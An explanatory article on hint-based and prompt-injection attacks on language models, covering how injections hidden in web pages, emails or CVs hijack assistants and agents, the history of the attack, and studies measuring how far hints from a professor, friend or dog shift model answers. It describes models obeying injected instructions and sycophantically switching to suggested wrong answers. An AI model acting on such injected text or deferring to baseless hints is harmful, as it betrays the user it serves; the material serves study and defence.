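# Hint-based and prompt-injection attacks on language models: how they work and how resistance is tested

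## What a hint and a prompt injection are

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt, computes which piece of text is likely to come next, appends that piece and repeats until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies now also build them into search engines, email programs and shopping assistants. In those products, much of the text in the prompt comes from strangers, such as people who write web pages, send emails or sell goods online.

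A *hint* is text in the prompt that points to a particular answer without giving evidence for it, and models tend to drift towards that answer. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that someone places in the model's input to override what the developer or the user asked for. Researchers test resistance to both by adding them to prompts and recording what the model does. The results depend a lot on how hard the attacker tries, so a model that withstands a long list of known attacks may still fail against a new one.

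Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to summarise a web page about two blenders and say which is better. If the page claims that product B is the best on the market but gives no test, price or review in support, that claim is a hint. If the page instead contains a line ordering AI assistants to send an email to an address the shopper has never seen, that order is a prompt injection. The shopper's request is the same in both cases, and if the order is in white letters on a white background, the shopper notices nothing odd about the page.

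### One sequence of tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a long one. To handle the shopper's request, the software around the model joins several texts into one sequence of tokens: the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the shopper's message, the page's contents, and whatever the model has written so far. The model then continues the sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security holes in such applications to this arrangement. Because data and instructions arrive through the same channel, an attacker who controls some of the data can write instructions there.

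Developers do mark who wrote what. They wrap each stretch of text in *role tags*, which are themselves just more tokens in the sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what the tags should mean to a model:

- A system tag marks the developer's instructions, which outrank everything else.
- A user tag marks text from outside that calls for a response and could be hostile.
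- An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier replies.
- A reasoning tag marks the model's own working-out before it replies, which it should trust and act on.
- A tool tag marks material from elsewhere, such as a web page, which the model should use and never obey.

This ranking is called the *instruction hierarchy*. Under it, the order to send an email has no authority because the page arrives inside tool tags.

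But the model follows the hierarchy only as far as training has taught it to, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there is no "data" or "instruction" inside the model, only a next token to predict.

To test how well the convention holds in practice, Ye and colleagues built a *role probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates which role the model has assigned to each token. They trained it on ordinary web text, putting identical passages inside each of the five kinds of tag so that the probe could learn only from the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average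 probability of 85% of being reasoning. That figure was 83% when the researchers removed every tag and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. With the user tags, the probe gave those passages an average probability of only 2% of being user text.

A passage that sounds like reasoning registers as reasoning, whatever its label. Similarly, in further models, text in a user's style registered mostly as user text even inside tool tags. The order in the email is in the same situation if its author writes it the way a shopper would. A probe shows what an observer can read from the activations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues have some evidence about behaviour too, in the form of a strong correlation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least role confusion and 70%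 where it found the most.

### How an agent works

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hardening agents against injection, describes the cycle. The model's input starts with the system prompt and the user's task, both of which the agent can trust. At each step the model writes some text and, if it needs anything, one or more tool calls, such as fetching a page or searching an inbox. The surrounding software runs the calls and appends the results to the input, and the model continues from there. The run ends when the model completes a step without calling a tool.

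The shopper's request takes two steps. First, the model calls a tool that fetches the page, and the software appends the page's text. Then the model writes its summary and stops. If the page contains the instruction to send an email and the assistant has an email tool, the model may call that tool in the second step instead.

Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents because the shopper can discard a bad sentence in a summary but can't take back an email once the tool has sent it. Whatever a tool returns also stays in the sequence, so the injected instruction is part of the input at every later step of the run, and a longer task gives the model more occasions to act on it. The attacker needs very little access. In He and colleagues' account, the attacker controls only some of the outside content that the tools return, and has no control over the system prompt, the user's request, the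 model's weights or its past actions.

### Hints, injections and jailbreaks

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple kind of hint. It adds a line to the end of a multiple-choice question saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thinks a certain option is the answer, and asking what the model thinks. The line contains no order or argument. The researchers choose the named option, called the *target answer*, without regard to whether it is correct, so a line that names the correct answer also counts as a hint.

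A professor's opinion is arguably weak evidence, since professors presumably do better than chance on exam questions, and a model that gives it a little weight isn't obviously making a mistake, whereas a dog's opinion is no evidence. The product page's bare claim that B is the best falls somewhere between the two, probably nearer the dog's opinion, because anyone who sells B would write it. The assistant may well report that the page calls B the best, but its own verdict on A and B should be the one it would have reached without that sentence.

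Prompt injections are direct or indirect, depending on who the attacker is. In a *direct prompt injection*, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party places instructions in content that the model reads while serving its user. NIST separates the two by the access each requires. A direct attacker can send queries to the model, and an indirect attacker can change a resource that the model will later read. David C gives an example of an indirect injection that needs no technical skill. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains an invisible instruction to approve it for interview.

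A *jailbreak* is a prompt with which a user tries to get a model to do something its developer forbids. For example, the shopper might invent a story to get dangerous instructions from the shopping assistant. Some writers also use "hint" for a jailbreak that implies a forbidden aim without stating it, which is different from a hint towards an answer.

| | Who writes the text | What the attacker wants | Needs an instruction? | Correct response |
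|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Anyone, including an innocent user | The target answer (there may be no attacker) | No | Ignore the hint and answer as if it were absent |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | To override the developer's instructions | Yes | Keep to the developer's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, in content that the model reads | An action or output that the user did not ask for | Yes | Ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task |
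| Jailbreak | The user | Something that the developer forbids | Yes, at least an implied request | Refuse |

The last column matters most for testing. Refusal is a complete answer to a jailbreak, as He and colleagues point out, because the task is harmful and refusing it deprives nobody of anything legitimate. Under an indirect injection, the task is harmless and the user still wants it done. An assistant that stops at the first suspicious line avoids sending the email, but it also fails to give the shopper a summary, and anyone who can edit a web page could stop it from working. The assistant has to ignore the one bad line and keep using the text around it.

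Sources don't all use these terms as the table does. NIST classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack, its term for any attack by the system's main user. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection only if it imitates a more trusted role, such as by posing as the system prompt. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the attacker is always a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Two published figures for "prompt injection" may therefore refer to different kinds of attack.

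### Where the terms come from

The name dates from 2022. On 11 September of that year Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage was itself an order to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside had extended his request with a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed a name for the attack: Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, blamed the way developers build prompts, by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. (He was not quite the first to use the phrase. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022.)

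People immediately began proposing defenses and looking for ways around them. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted passage in quotation marks inside a fixed data format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that got around this defense. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers quickly got it to write gibberish and repeat its own instructions.

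All of these attackers typed to the model themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) argued that an attacker could instead plant instructions in the outside text that search engines and assistants had begun to retrieve and feed to models, then wait for someone else's model to read them. The researchers named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. One test, similar to the shopper's case, used the Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

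Research on hints developed separately, out of work on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to change their answers to match what a user suggests. Guo and colleagues present their experiments as a continuation of work by Turpin and colleagues, who studied biasing cues in prompts in 2023, and by Chen and colleagues in 2025.

People still disagree about what sort of problem prompt injection is. Willison compared it to SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database runs it. Websites can prevent this by sending the command and the input to the database separately, and in 2022 Willison hoped for a model with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two such slots and still followed instructions in the data slot. By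 April 2023, Willison thought the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time.

David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous, because it leads developers to expect a fix of that kind. He prefers to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely, and that developers should limit what a hijacked model can do. OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing. It trains its models to recognise and ignore injections, but also uses monitoring and restricts what the models can reach. The role-probe results support David C on the narrower question of whether labels separate data from instructions, because in the models that Ye and colleagues examined, the style of the text mostly overrode the labels.

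### Counting successful attacks

Researchers compare models or defences using the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. If the shopper's assistant reads the page containing the instruction to send an email in 100 test runs and sends the email in 7 of them, the ASR is 7%, regardless of how good its summaries were.

The figure depends on who wrote the attacks. A *fixed attack set* is a collection of attack texts that testers write in advance and do not adapt to the model or defence under test. An *adaptive attacker* designs the attack around the defence, revises it after each attempt, or both. He and colleagues test their agents both ways, with ready-made injections inserted once into the outside content and with automated attackers that may need hundreds of tries at a single task.

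## How a hint shifts a model's answer

### The kinds of hint

In 2025 Chen and colleagues set a pattern for later tests when they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and ran them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried the same six kinds on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public:

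- An expert's opinion. A line reports that a professor of the subject believes a certain option is the answer.
- The model's supposed earlier answer. The prompt claims that the model chose this option in a previous conversation.
- A visual pattern. Young adds no text for this one and simply reorders the options so that the target answer always comes first.
- An answer key in metadata. Tags that look like part of the dataset's formatting name the target answer.
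- Grading code. The prompt gives away which letter the automatic grader will accept. Chen and colleagues used a snippet of Python for this, and Young used plain English.
- Improperly obtained information. The prompt claims that the answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key.

In Young's tests, the target answer was always wrong, and the hints were worded more explicitly than the originals. Averaged over the six kinds of hint, the share of hinted runs in which a model switched to the target answer ranged from 20.2% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B). The claim of a stolen answer key changed the most answers, followed by the professor, the grading rule, the metadata, the supposed earlier answer and the reordered options. The kind of hint also mattered in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), where models followed 45.5% of the hints that appealed to pleasing the user and 15.5%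 of those in metadata.

A ranking like this is hard to interpret because the hints differ in how much evidence they provide. A genuine answer key would settle the question, so a model that follows a leaked one may be cheating, but its choice is reasonable. The order of the options provides no evidence. Counting switches also loses information, because a hint that raises the target answer's probability from 45% to 55% can change the model's most likely answer, while one with a much larger effect, from 1% to 40%, may not.

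### Measuring the shift in log-odds

Guo and colleagues avoid both problems by changing only who holds the opinion (a professor, a friend or a dog) and by estimating probabilities instead of counting switches. They tested three reasoning models of 2 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they picked 800 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question, and one target answer for each question. They used preliminary runs to choose these pairs so that the model's chance of giving the target answer without a hint ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1.

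They then asked each model every question without a hint and with a hint from each source, using 500 runs per condition for Qwen and Gemma and 200 for SmolLM3. They estimated the probability of the target answer as the share of runs that ended in it.

The effect of a hint is the change in the *log-odds* of the target answer. If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An answer with 20% probability has odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of about −1.39. A shift of +2 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which brings them to 1.85 to 1 and the probability to about 65%. The same shift would take an answer from 50% to 88%, or from 95% to 99%, so equal shifts in log-odds can produce very different gains in percentage points.

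The log-odds scale suits the data because the average shift on it is nearly constant between starting probabilities of 10% and 90%, for every model and source. Guo and colleagues fitted the hinted log-odds as a straight line in the unhinted log-odds and found slopes between 0.92 and 1.09, where a slope of 1 means a constant shift. Above 90% the measured shift shrinks, at least partly because a model that gives the target answer in 500 runs out of 500 cannot show a larger effect.

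The dog's opinion shifted answers by an average of +2.40 in Qwen and +2.08 in Gemma, and one of Qwen's reasoning traces contains the line "Maybe the dog knows basic physics." The friend's opinion had almost the same effect as the dog's, while the professor's had a larger one, +3.86 in Qwen and +3.42 in Gemma. In Qwen, an answer that starts at 20% would rise to about 73% after the average dog hint and 92% after the average professor hint.

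### The exponential tilt

A shift in the target's log-odds leaves open what happens to the other three options. Guo and colleagues propose that nothing happens to them beyond making room. If $\pi(j \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives option $j$ to question $q$ without a hint, and $H_{i,s}$ is a hint from source $s$ towards option $i$, their formula for the hinted distribution is

$$\hat{\pi}(j \mid q, H_{i,s}) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(j \mid q)\, e^{\Delta} & \text{if } j = i, \\ \pi(j \mid q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

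The formula multiplies the target's probability by $e^{\Delta}$, then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is an *exponential tilt*, and $\Delta$ is the shift in log-odds. In a made-up example, the model answers C 20% of the time without a hint, and the hint points to C. The table uses a shift of +2, a little below the average when the source is a dog, and one of +0.44, the average Guo and colleagues found for a source that the prompt calls malicious.

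| Answer | No hint | Shift of +0.44 | Shift of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0% | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| B | 25.0% | 22.5% | 11.0% |
| C (target) | 20.0% | 28.0% | 64.9% |
| D | 15.0% | 13.5% | 6.6% |

A is 1.6 times as likely as B in every column. A is still the most common answer after the small shift, so a test that only checked whether the most common answer changed would show no effect.

To check the formula, the researchers gave each pair and source its own $\Delta$ and measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and observed distributions. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The tilt's predictions had 95% to 99% less divergence than predictions that assumed the hint had no effect.

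That result is slightly weaker than it sounds. Because the shift is fitted separately to each case, it always matches the target's probability, and after a strong hint the other options have little probability left to get wrong. The other three options show small departures from the tilt. In Qwen, a non-target answer that was three times as likely as another became about 3.5 times as likely under a hint. The tilt is therefore a good approximation, but not exact, even in these models.

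### Source strength and susceptibility

Individual questions vary a lot around the average shift, and most of that variation isn't noise. A question on which the dog sways the model strongly tends to be one on which the friend does too. Across pairs, the correlation between the dog's shift and the friend's is 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shift into two parts:

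$$\Delta(q, H_{i,s}) = \alpha_s + \eta(q, i).$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the *source strength*, one number for each source, and $\eta(q,i)$ is the *susceptibility* of the pair $(q,i)$, which is the same whoever gives the hint. If a hint from a dog shifts pairs by +2.4 on average and one from a professor by +3.9, a pair with susceptibility +1 should shift by about +3.4 for the dog and +4.9 for the professor.

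Fitting a separate shift to every combination of 800 pairs and three sources requires 2,400 numbers. Splitting each shift into a part for the pair and a part for the source requires 802 and fits almost as well, removing 92.7% to 97.8% of the divergence, depending on the model.

A harder test is to predict responses not used in the fit. For each pair, the researchers set aside all the hinted runs from one source. They estimated the pair's susceptibility from the other two sources, took the missing source's strength from its effect on other pairs, and predicted the answers they had set aside. Compared with using source strength alone, adding susceptibility cut the average error to about a quarter in Qwen (0.057 to 0.015) and Gemma (0.109 to 0.026), and to about a third in SmolLM3 (0.076 to 0.027).

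The split predicts, with some accuracy, how a model will respond to a hint from a professor if its responses to hints from a friend and a dog have already been measured on the same question. This doesn't work for new questions, because nobody yet knows how to tell from a question's text how easily a hint will shift the model's answer.

### What a hint should be worth

Some shift may be reasonable. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a person's opinion as evidence. Their descriptive measure of sycophancy is how much more a model's answer shifts when an opinion comes from the user than when the same opinion comes from a third party.

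Guo and colleagues take a different route and calculate how far the evidence should move the answer. Suppose a source picks the correct option with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If C is correct, the source names C with probability $r$. If C is wrong, it names C with probability $(1-r)/3$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds on C by the ratio of those two numbers, which gives a shift of

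$$\Delta_{\text{Bayes}}(r) = \log\left(\frac{3r}{1-r}\right).$$

At $r = 25\%$ the source is guessing and the shift is zero. The shift is positive above 25% and negative below it, since a source that does worse than guessing is a reason to pick a different answer. The formula doesn't include the model's own estimate of how likely C is, because the starting odds already account for it.

Running the formula backwards gives the accuracy that would justify a given shift. To justify Qwen's average shift of +2.40, the dog would have to be right on about 79% of MMLU questions, compared with about 73% for Gemma. The shift toward the dog's answer is more clearly a mistake than the shift toward the professor's, which would require the professor to be right about 94% of the time for Qwen and 91% for Gemma. Those rates are high but not absurd for someone answering in their own field, though the prompt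 doesn't give the professor's field.

The appropriate shift also depends on whether the source's errors are random. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a formula that doesn't assume they are, in which the shift is $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$ minus the logarithm of the chance that the source, when wrong, would name this particular answer. A source that is right 70% of the time and errs at random among three wrong options should produce a shift of +1.95. If it names this particular answer in 90% of its errors, the shift should be only +0.95.

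A hint from a source with a stake in the answer can provide no evidence. The seller of product B would call it the best blender whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the hint should not shift the model's answer. Following a hint is reasonable only to the extent that the source is more likely to name the answer if it is right than if it is wrong.

### Stated accuracy

Guo and colleagues tested whether Qwen and Gemma behave like this. The prompt now described the source as an "independent predictor" with a stated accuracy and random errors. They used 200 pairs per model and kept each pair's target fixed, so only the stated accuracy changed between conditions. The benchmark in the table is the Bayesian shift.

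| Stated accuracy | Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

As the predictor's accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the benchmark moves by 5.89 units, Qwen by 1.46 and Gemma by 0.40. Both models shift strongly towards the answer chosen by a predictor that is only guessing. They even shift towards the answer chosen by a predictor that is never right, although its choice should rule that answer out.

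The models' responses barely depend on the source's stated accuracy. At a stated accuracy of 95%, Qwen's average shift is close to the benchmark and Gemma's is far too small, so it isn't quite right to say that the models trust sources too much. In Gemma, the mere presence of a suggestion accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The small models moved toward an option even when the prompt said that the predictor choosing it was always wrong, which implies that the option is wrong. An inability to turn percentages into likelihood ratios therefore probably doesn't fully explain their behavior. They do move away from an option when the wording is direct. When the prompt says the professor thinks the answer is *not* X, the average shift is −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma, enough to lower an answer's probability from 20% to about 1% and 5%, respectively. This shift varies more with the starting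 probability than the shift from a positive hint does, so a constant describes it less well.

### Sources that the prompt tells the model to distrust

A prompt can also explicitly warn the model about a source. Guo and colleagues replaced the professor with a malicious actor who is trying to mislead the model, and reran all 800 pairs. The average shift was +0.44 in both Qwen and Gemma. That shift raises an answer's probability from 20% to about 28%, whereas the dog's hint raises it to about 73% in Qwen and 67% in Gemma.

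So the models do heavily discount a suggestion from a declared enemy. The effect varies widely, though, with a standard deviation across pairs of 1.1 in Qwen and 1.2 in Gemma, and on many questions the model moved away from the suggestion. In some reasoning traces, the model rejects the option because a malicious actor chose it. In others, it treats the sentence as an order, and one of Qwen's traces includes the words "It is an instruction to me". In that trace, the sentence worked much like a prompt injection, even though it contained no order.

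The spread is also partly predictable. From the 425 pairs where Qwen's target answer was wrong, the researchers picked the 20% that had moved most under the friend's hint. On those pairs, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a random choice of similar pairs. Someone who wanted to mislead the model could find the questions where it is easiest to sway by asking them with an innocent hint.

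The case closest to the shopper's web page is a hint inside retrieved text. The researchers put the professor's or the dog's opinion in a mock excerpt from an external question-and-answer page, on 200 pairs per model, nearly all with wrong targets. In a further condition they added a sentence before the excerpt that called it untrusted and told the model not to rely on the answer it suggested. The average shifts were:

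| | Qwen, professor | Qwen, dog | Gemma, professor | Gemma, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hint | +3.68 | +2.23 | +3.03 | +1.91 |
| In a retrieved excerpt | +3.67 | +2.01 | +3.60 | +3.18 |
| Excerpt with warning | +1.71 | +0.99 | +2.06 | +1.63 |

Moving the opinion into an excerpt barely changed its effect on Qwen's answers but increased its effect on Gemma's, especially about the dog. The warning reduced every shift by 1 to 2 units, but all of them stayed well above zero. If Qwen's answer about the dog started at 20%, it would rise to about 65% without the warning and 40% with it. A developer who adds such a warning gets partial protection, at least in models of this size. The excerpt and the warning were both in the user's message, so the experiment doesn't test text that arrives inside tool tags.

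### Reward training as a possible cause

Developers usually finish a chatbot with some form of reward training, which makes the model more likely to give replies that a scoring system rates highly. The scores are often based on people's preferences. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) cites earlier work which found that agreement with a user's stated views is among the best predictors of which reply people prefer. If so, training on these preferences would teach models to agree with users.

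Guo and colleagues consider training that gives a reward $R$ whenever the model gives the hinted answer and subtracts a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the base model. They calculate that the optimal model adds exactly $R/\beta$ to the hinted answer's log-odds and keeps the ratios between the other options' probabilities the same, a change called an exponential tilt.

But it's a tilt between different things from the ones in the experiments. The theory compares the trained model with the base model on the same hinted prompt, while the measurements compare a hinted prompt with an unhinted one in the trained model. To connect them, the researchers write the measured shift as

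$$\Delta = A + B - C.$$

$A$ is how far the hint already moved the target's log-odds in the base model. $B$ is how far training moved them on the hinted prompt, ideally $R/\beta$. $C$ is how far training moved them on the unhinted prompt, an unintended side effect. Suppose the target's log-odds in the base model are −1.0 without the hint and −0.5 with it, and that training raises them to −0.6 and +1.2. Then $A$ is 0.5, $B$ is 1.7, $C$ is 0.4, and the measured shift is 1.8. The equation holds by definition, whatever the cause of the shift, but the size of each part has to be measured.

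The researchers had no access to the training checkpoints of Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3, so they built a miniature version in which they could measure every part. A small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) learned 800 artificial four-choice questions and learned to use hints from two sources, one right about 47.5% of the time and the other guessing. They then rewarded the model equally for following either source.

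At the start of training, the guessing source's hints carried no information and had no effect, but after 5,000 updates they produced a substantial positive shift. The stronger source still had a larger effect. As in the real models, the average shift was roughly level across the middle range of probabilities and fell near 1. The miniature model also showed shared susceptibility, with a correlation of about 0.80 between shifts under the two sources. The correlation fell to 0.32 once the researchers added back the side effect $C$, so much of the shared susceptibility came from changes that training had made to the model's unhinted answers.

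These results show that rewarding agreement can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They added the reward for following hints themselves, whereas nobody outside the companies knows how strongly, if at all, the real training favoured hinted answers. They also chose the 5,000-update checkpoint because its curves resembled those of the language models, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence. The fall in correlation depends on the choice of pairs. Over all 3,200 pairs, some of which have essentially impossible answers as targets, adding back $C$ raises the correlation.

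Evidence from real models suggests that reward training is at most part of the reason models give way to pressure. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including *base models*, which have had no chat or reward training. Each model chose between a correct answer that it preferred and a false one, with pressure then added towards the false one. On the same items, the base models switched to the false answer 23.3% of the time and the finished chat versions 16.3%. So $A$ is far from zero, and later training as a whole usually made models harder to sway.

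Chat training made models more resistant to hints mainly by making them surer of the correct answer to begin with. Relative to the spread of their own confidence, the chat models were no more resistant to a given hint than the base models. The benefit was also unreliable in small models. The chat version was more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, the size that Guo and colleagues studied.

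### Larger models and open-ended answers

Guo and colleagues measured the tilt in three small models, using multiple-choice questions and one form of hint sentence. Their method uses up to 500 reasoning runs per question and condition, which would cost too much on a large model, and they leave open whether large models follow the same formula.

Wording alone could change the result considerably. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with twelve different wordings of the pressure. Compared with a standard wording, the new ones lowered the average rate at which models gave way by 13 to 29 percentage points. For one model, individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard to 8 above it. Specific figures such as +2.40 for a dog were measured with one sentence and may not hold for others.

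Kawada and Kellis come closest to repeating the experiment at scale. They worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters and problems such as $4 \times 28 + 15$, where the answer is a number instead of a letter. A user or a tool proposed a value, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for that value and the correct one, before and after. They too found a boost for the proposed answer, but with a difference:

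$$\text{final margin} = w \times \text{prior margin} + \text{tilt}.$$

A margin here is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, and $w$ is the weight that the model's own earlier view keeps. For a Bayesian, $w$ is 1, and the slopes that Guo and colleagues measured are close to that. In the nine models of the arithmetic test, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model favours the correct answer by a margin of 2 and a hint adds 2 in favour of a wrong one, the two answers end up equally likely when $w$ is 1. When $w$ is 0.4, the wrong answer wins by a margin of 1.2, or about 77% to 23%. The hint also raised the probability of other numbers near the proposed one, an effect that can't be detected when the answers are multiple-choice letters.

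Kawada and Kellis read probabilities directly at the point where the answer begins, whereas Guo and colleagues sampled answers after free reasoning. The gap between their results could come from the reasoning, the type of question or the models, so the results don't contradict each other outright. The constant shift in log-odds may therefore be specific to the setting in which Guo and colleagues found it.

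Kawada and Kellis also found that, in all nine models, the weight was lower when the value came from a tool than when it came from a user. The models accepted more wrong answers from tools, too. Their results also suggest that more capable models won't necessarily see through bad hints. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed solution when asked to check it went on to use it in 93% to 100% of cases. Skill can even make a hint more harmful. A nearly correct wrong value raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems the models could hardly ever solve alone, but cut it from 76% to 22% on problems they usually could.

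*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,600 open-ended factual questions, each answerable in a word or short phrase. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and also included the Llama 4 family. Every model was most accurate when the user offered a correct opinion and least accurate when the user offered an incorrect one. Averaged over topics, an incorrect opinion changed 19.5% of right answers to wrong ones, and a correct opinion fixed 52.8% of wrong answers. Larger models kept more of their correct answers, but the improvement levelled off at around 10 billion parameters.

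The framing effects fit the examples of the professor and the dog reasonably well. An outside expert's opinion changed the models' answers a lot, while the user's own claim to be an expert made almost no difference. The strongest framing was "we think", which attributes the opinion to both the user and the model. It cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may change the task, since the model could be continuing a story in which it has already agreed.

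In other studies, model size is a poor predictor of how often a model switches its answer. In Young's tests, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had the second-highest switching rate, at 41.2%, while the smallest model, with 7 billion, switched only 26.3% of the time. *SyPS* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B was the least sensitive to social cues of the models it covered, but that sensitivity differed greatly among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

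*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate a screen, including one that runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It reports odds ratios, whose logarithms are shifts in log-odds. A preselected option moved the flagship models less than the smaller ones (+1.5 versus about +2.8 in log-odds), but a social cue conveying other people's opinions moved them more (+4.7 versus about +2.9). The analysis was exploratory and covered six models, so the exact figures may not hold up.

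## How resistance to hints is measured

### The paired test

Nearly all the figures in the last section come from one basic design. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint and compare the answers. They keep the rest of the prompt fixed, usually including the order of the options, so that only the hint can explain a consistent difference.

The difference has to be consistent because a model that samples its replies often changes its answer by chance. The made-up model in the last section answers A 40% of the time, B 25%, C 20% and D 15%. If researchers ask it twice without a hint, the two answers differ 71.5% of the time, and the model moves from another answer to C 16% of the time. If the second question includes a hint that shifts C by +2, the rate of moves to C rises to 52%. Researchers who ask only once with the hint and once without would attribute all 52 points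 to the hint, although 16 of them would have appeared anyway.

One control is to ask the unhinted question twice and count how many answers change. Another is to add text that points to no answer. De Marez and colleagues used five such texts, including a user's claim to be a professor and a promise of a reward that wasn't tied to any option. Each flipped fewer than 1% of answers, whereas texts that endorsed a false answer flipped between 17% and 55%. Merely adding text therefore caused hardly any of the effect in their test.

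Young reduced chance changes by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, and ran each question once without a hint. This takes little compute, but adding any extra line to the prompt can change the answer if the model nearly gave a different one, and a single run doesn't show how close it was.

Guo and colleagues' 500 runs per condition let them measure the shift on each question separately. If a target answer starts at 20% and rises to 65%, 500 runs with the hint and 500 without give the shift of +2 a standard error of about 0.15. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is about 0.73, which is too rough for comparing two questions. Extreme answers need a correction as well, since zero target answers in 500 runs would give log-odds of minus infinity. Guo and colleagues estimate the log-odds from $k$ target answers in $n$ runs as

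$$\log\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n-k+\tfrac12}.$$

With 500 runs, this estimate can't go above 6.91. If the model gives an answer in 495 of the 500 unhinted runs, the estimate for that answer is already 4.50, so even a very strong hint can raise it by at most 2.41.

Testers need hints toward both right and wrong answers to distinguish a model that checks hints against its own working from one that simply follows them. The first should accept right hints more often than wrong ones, while the second will accept both. Testers also need questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, because otherwise right hints can't improve its answers. De Marez and colleagues had the narrower aim of testing whether pressure would overturn knowledge the model already had, so they pushed it only toward wrong answers. They kept a question only if the model preferred the correct answer without pressure and had also produced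 it at least once in 20 free-form replies.

### Flips, accuracy and probability

Most studies report one or more of three scores:

- The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes to the target answer when the hint is added.
- The *fall in accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right without hints minus the share it gets right with wrong hints.
- The *probability difference* is $P(\text{target} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{target} \mid \text{no hint})$, which requires repeated runs or direct access to the model's probabilities.

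The flip rate has several definitions. De Marez and colleagues count only moves from the correct answer to the false target answer, while Young also counts moves from one wrong answer to another. Other researchers count any change of answer, whether or not the new answer is the target.

All three scores depend on how likely the model was to give the target answer before the hint. Suppose a hint towards a wrong answer raises the log-odds of that answer by 2 in each of two models. The first model's probability of giving the answer rises from 5% to 28%, and the second's rises from 50% to 88%. Every score ranks the first model as more resistant, but only because it was less likely to give the wrong answer before the hint.

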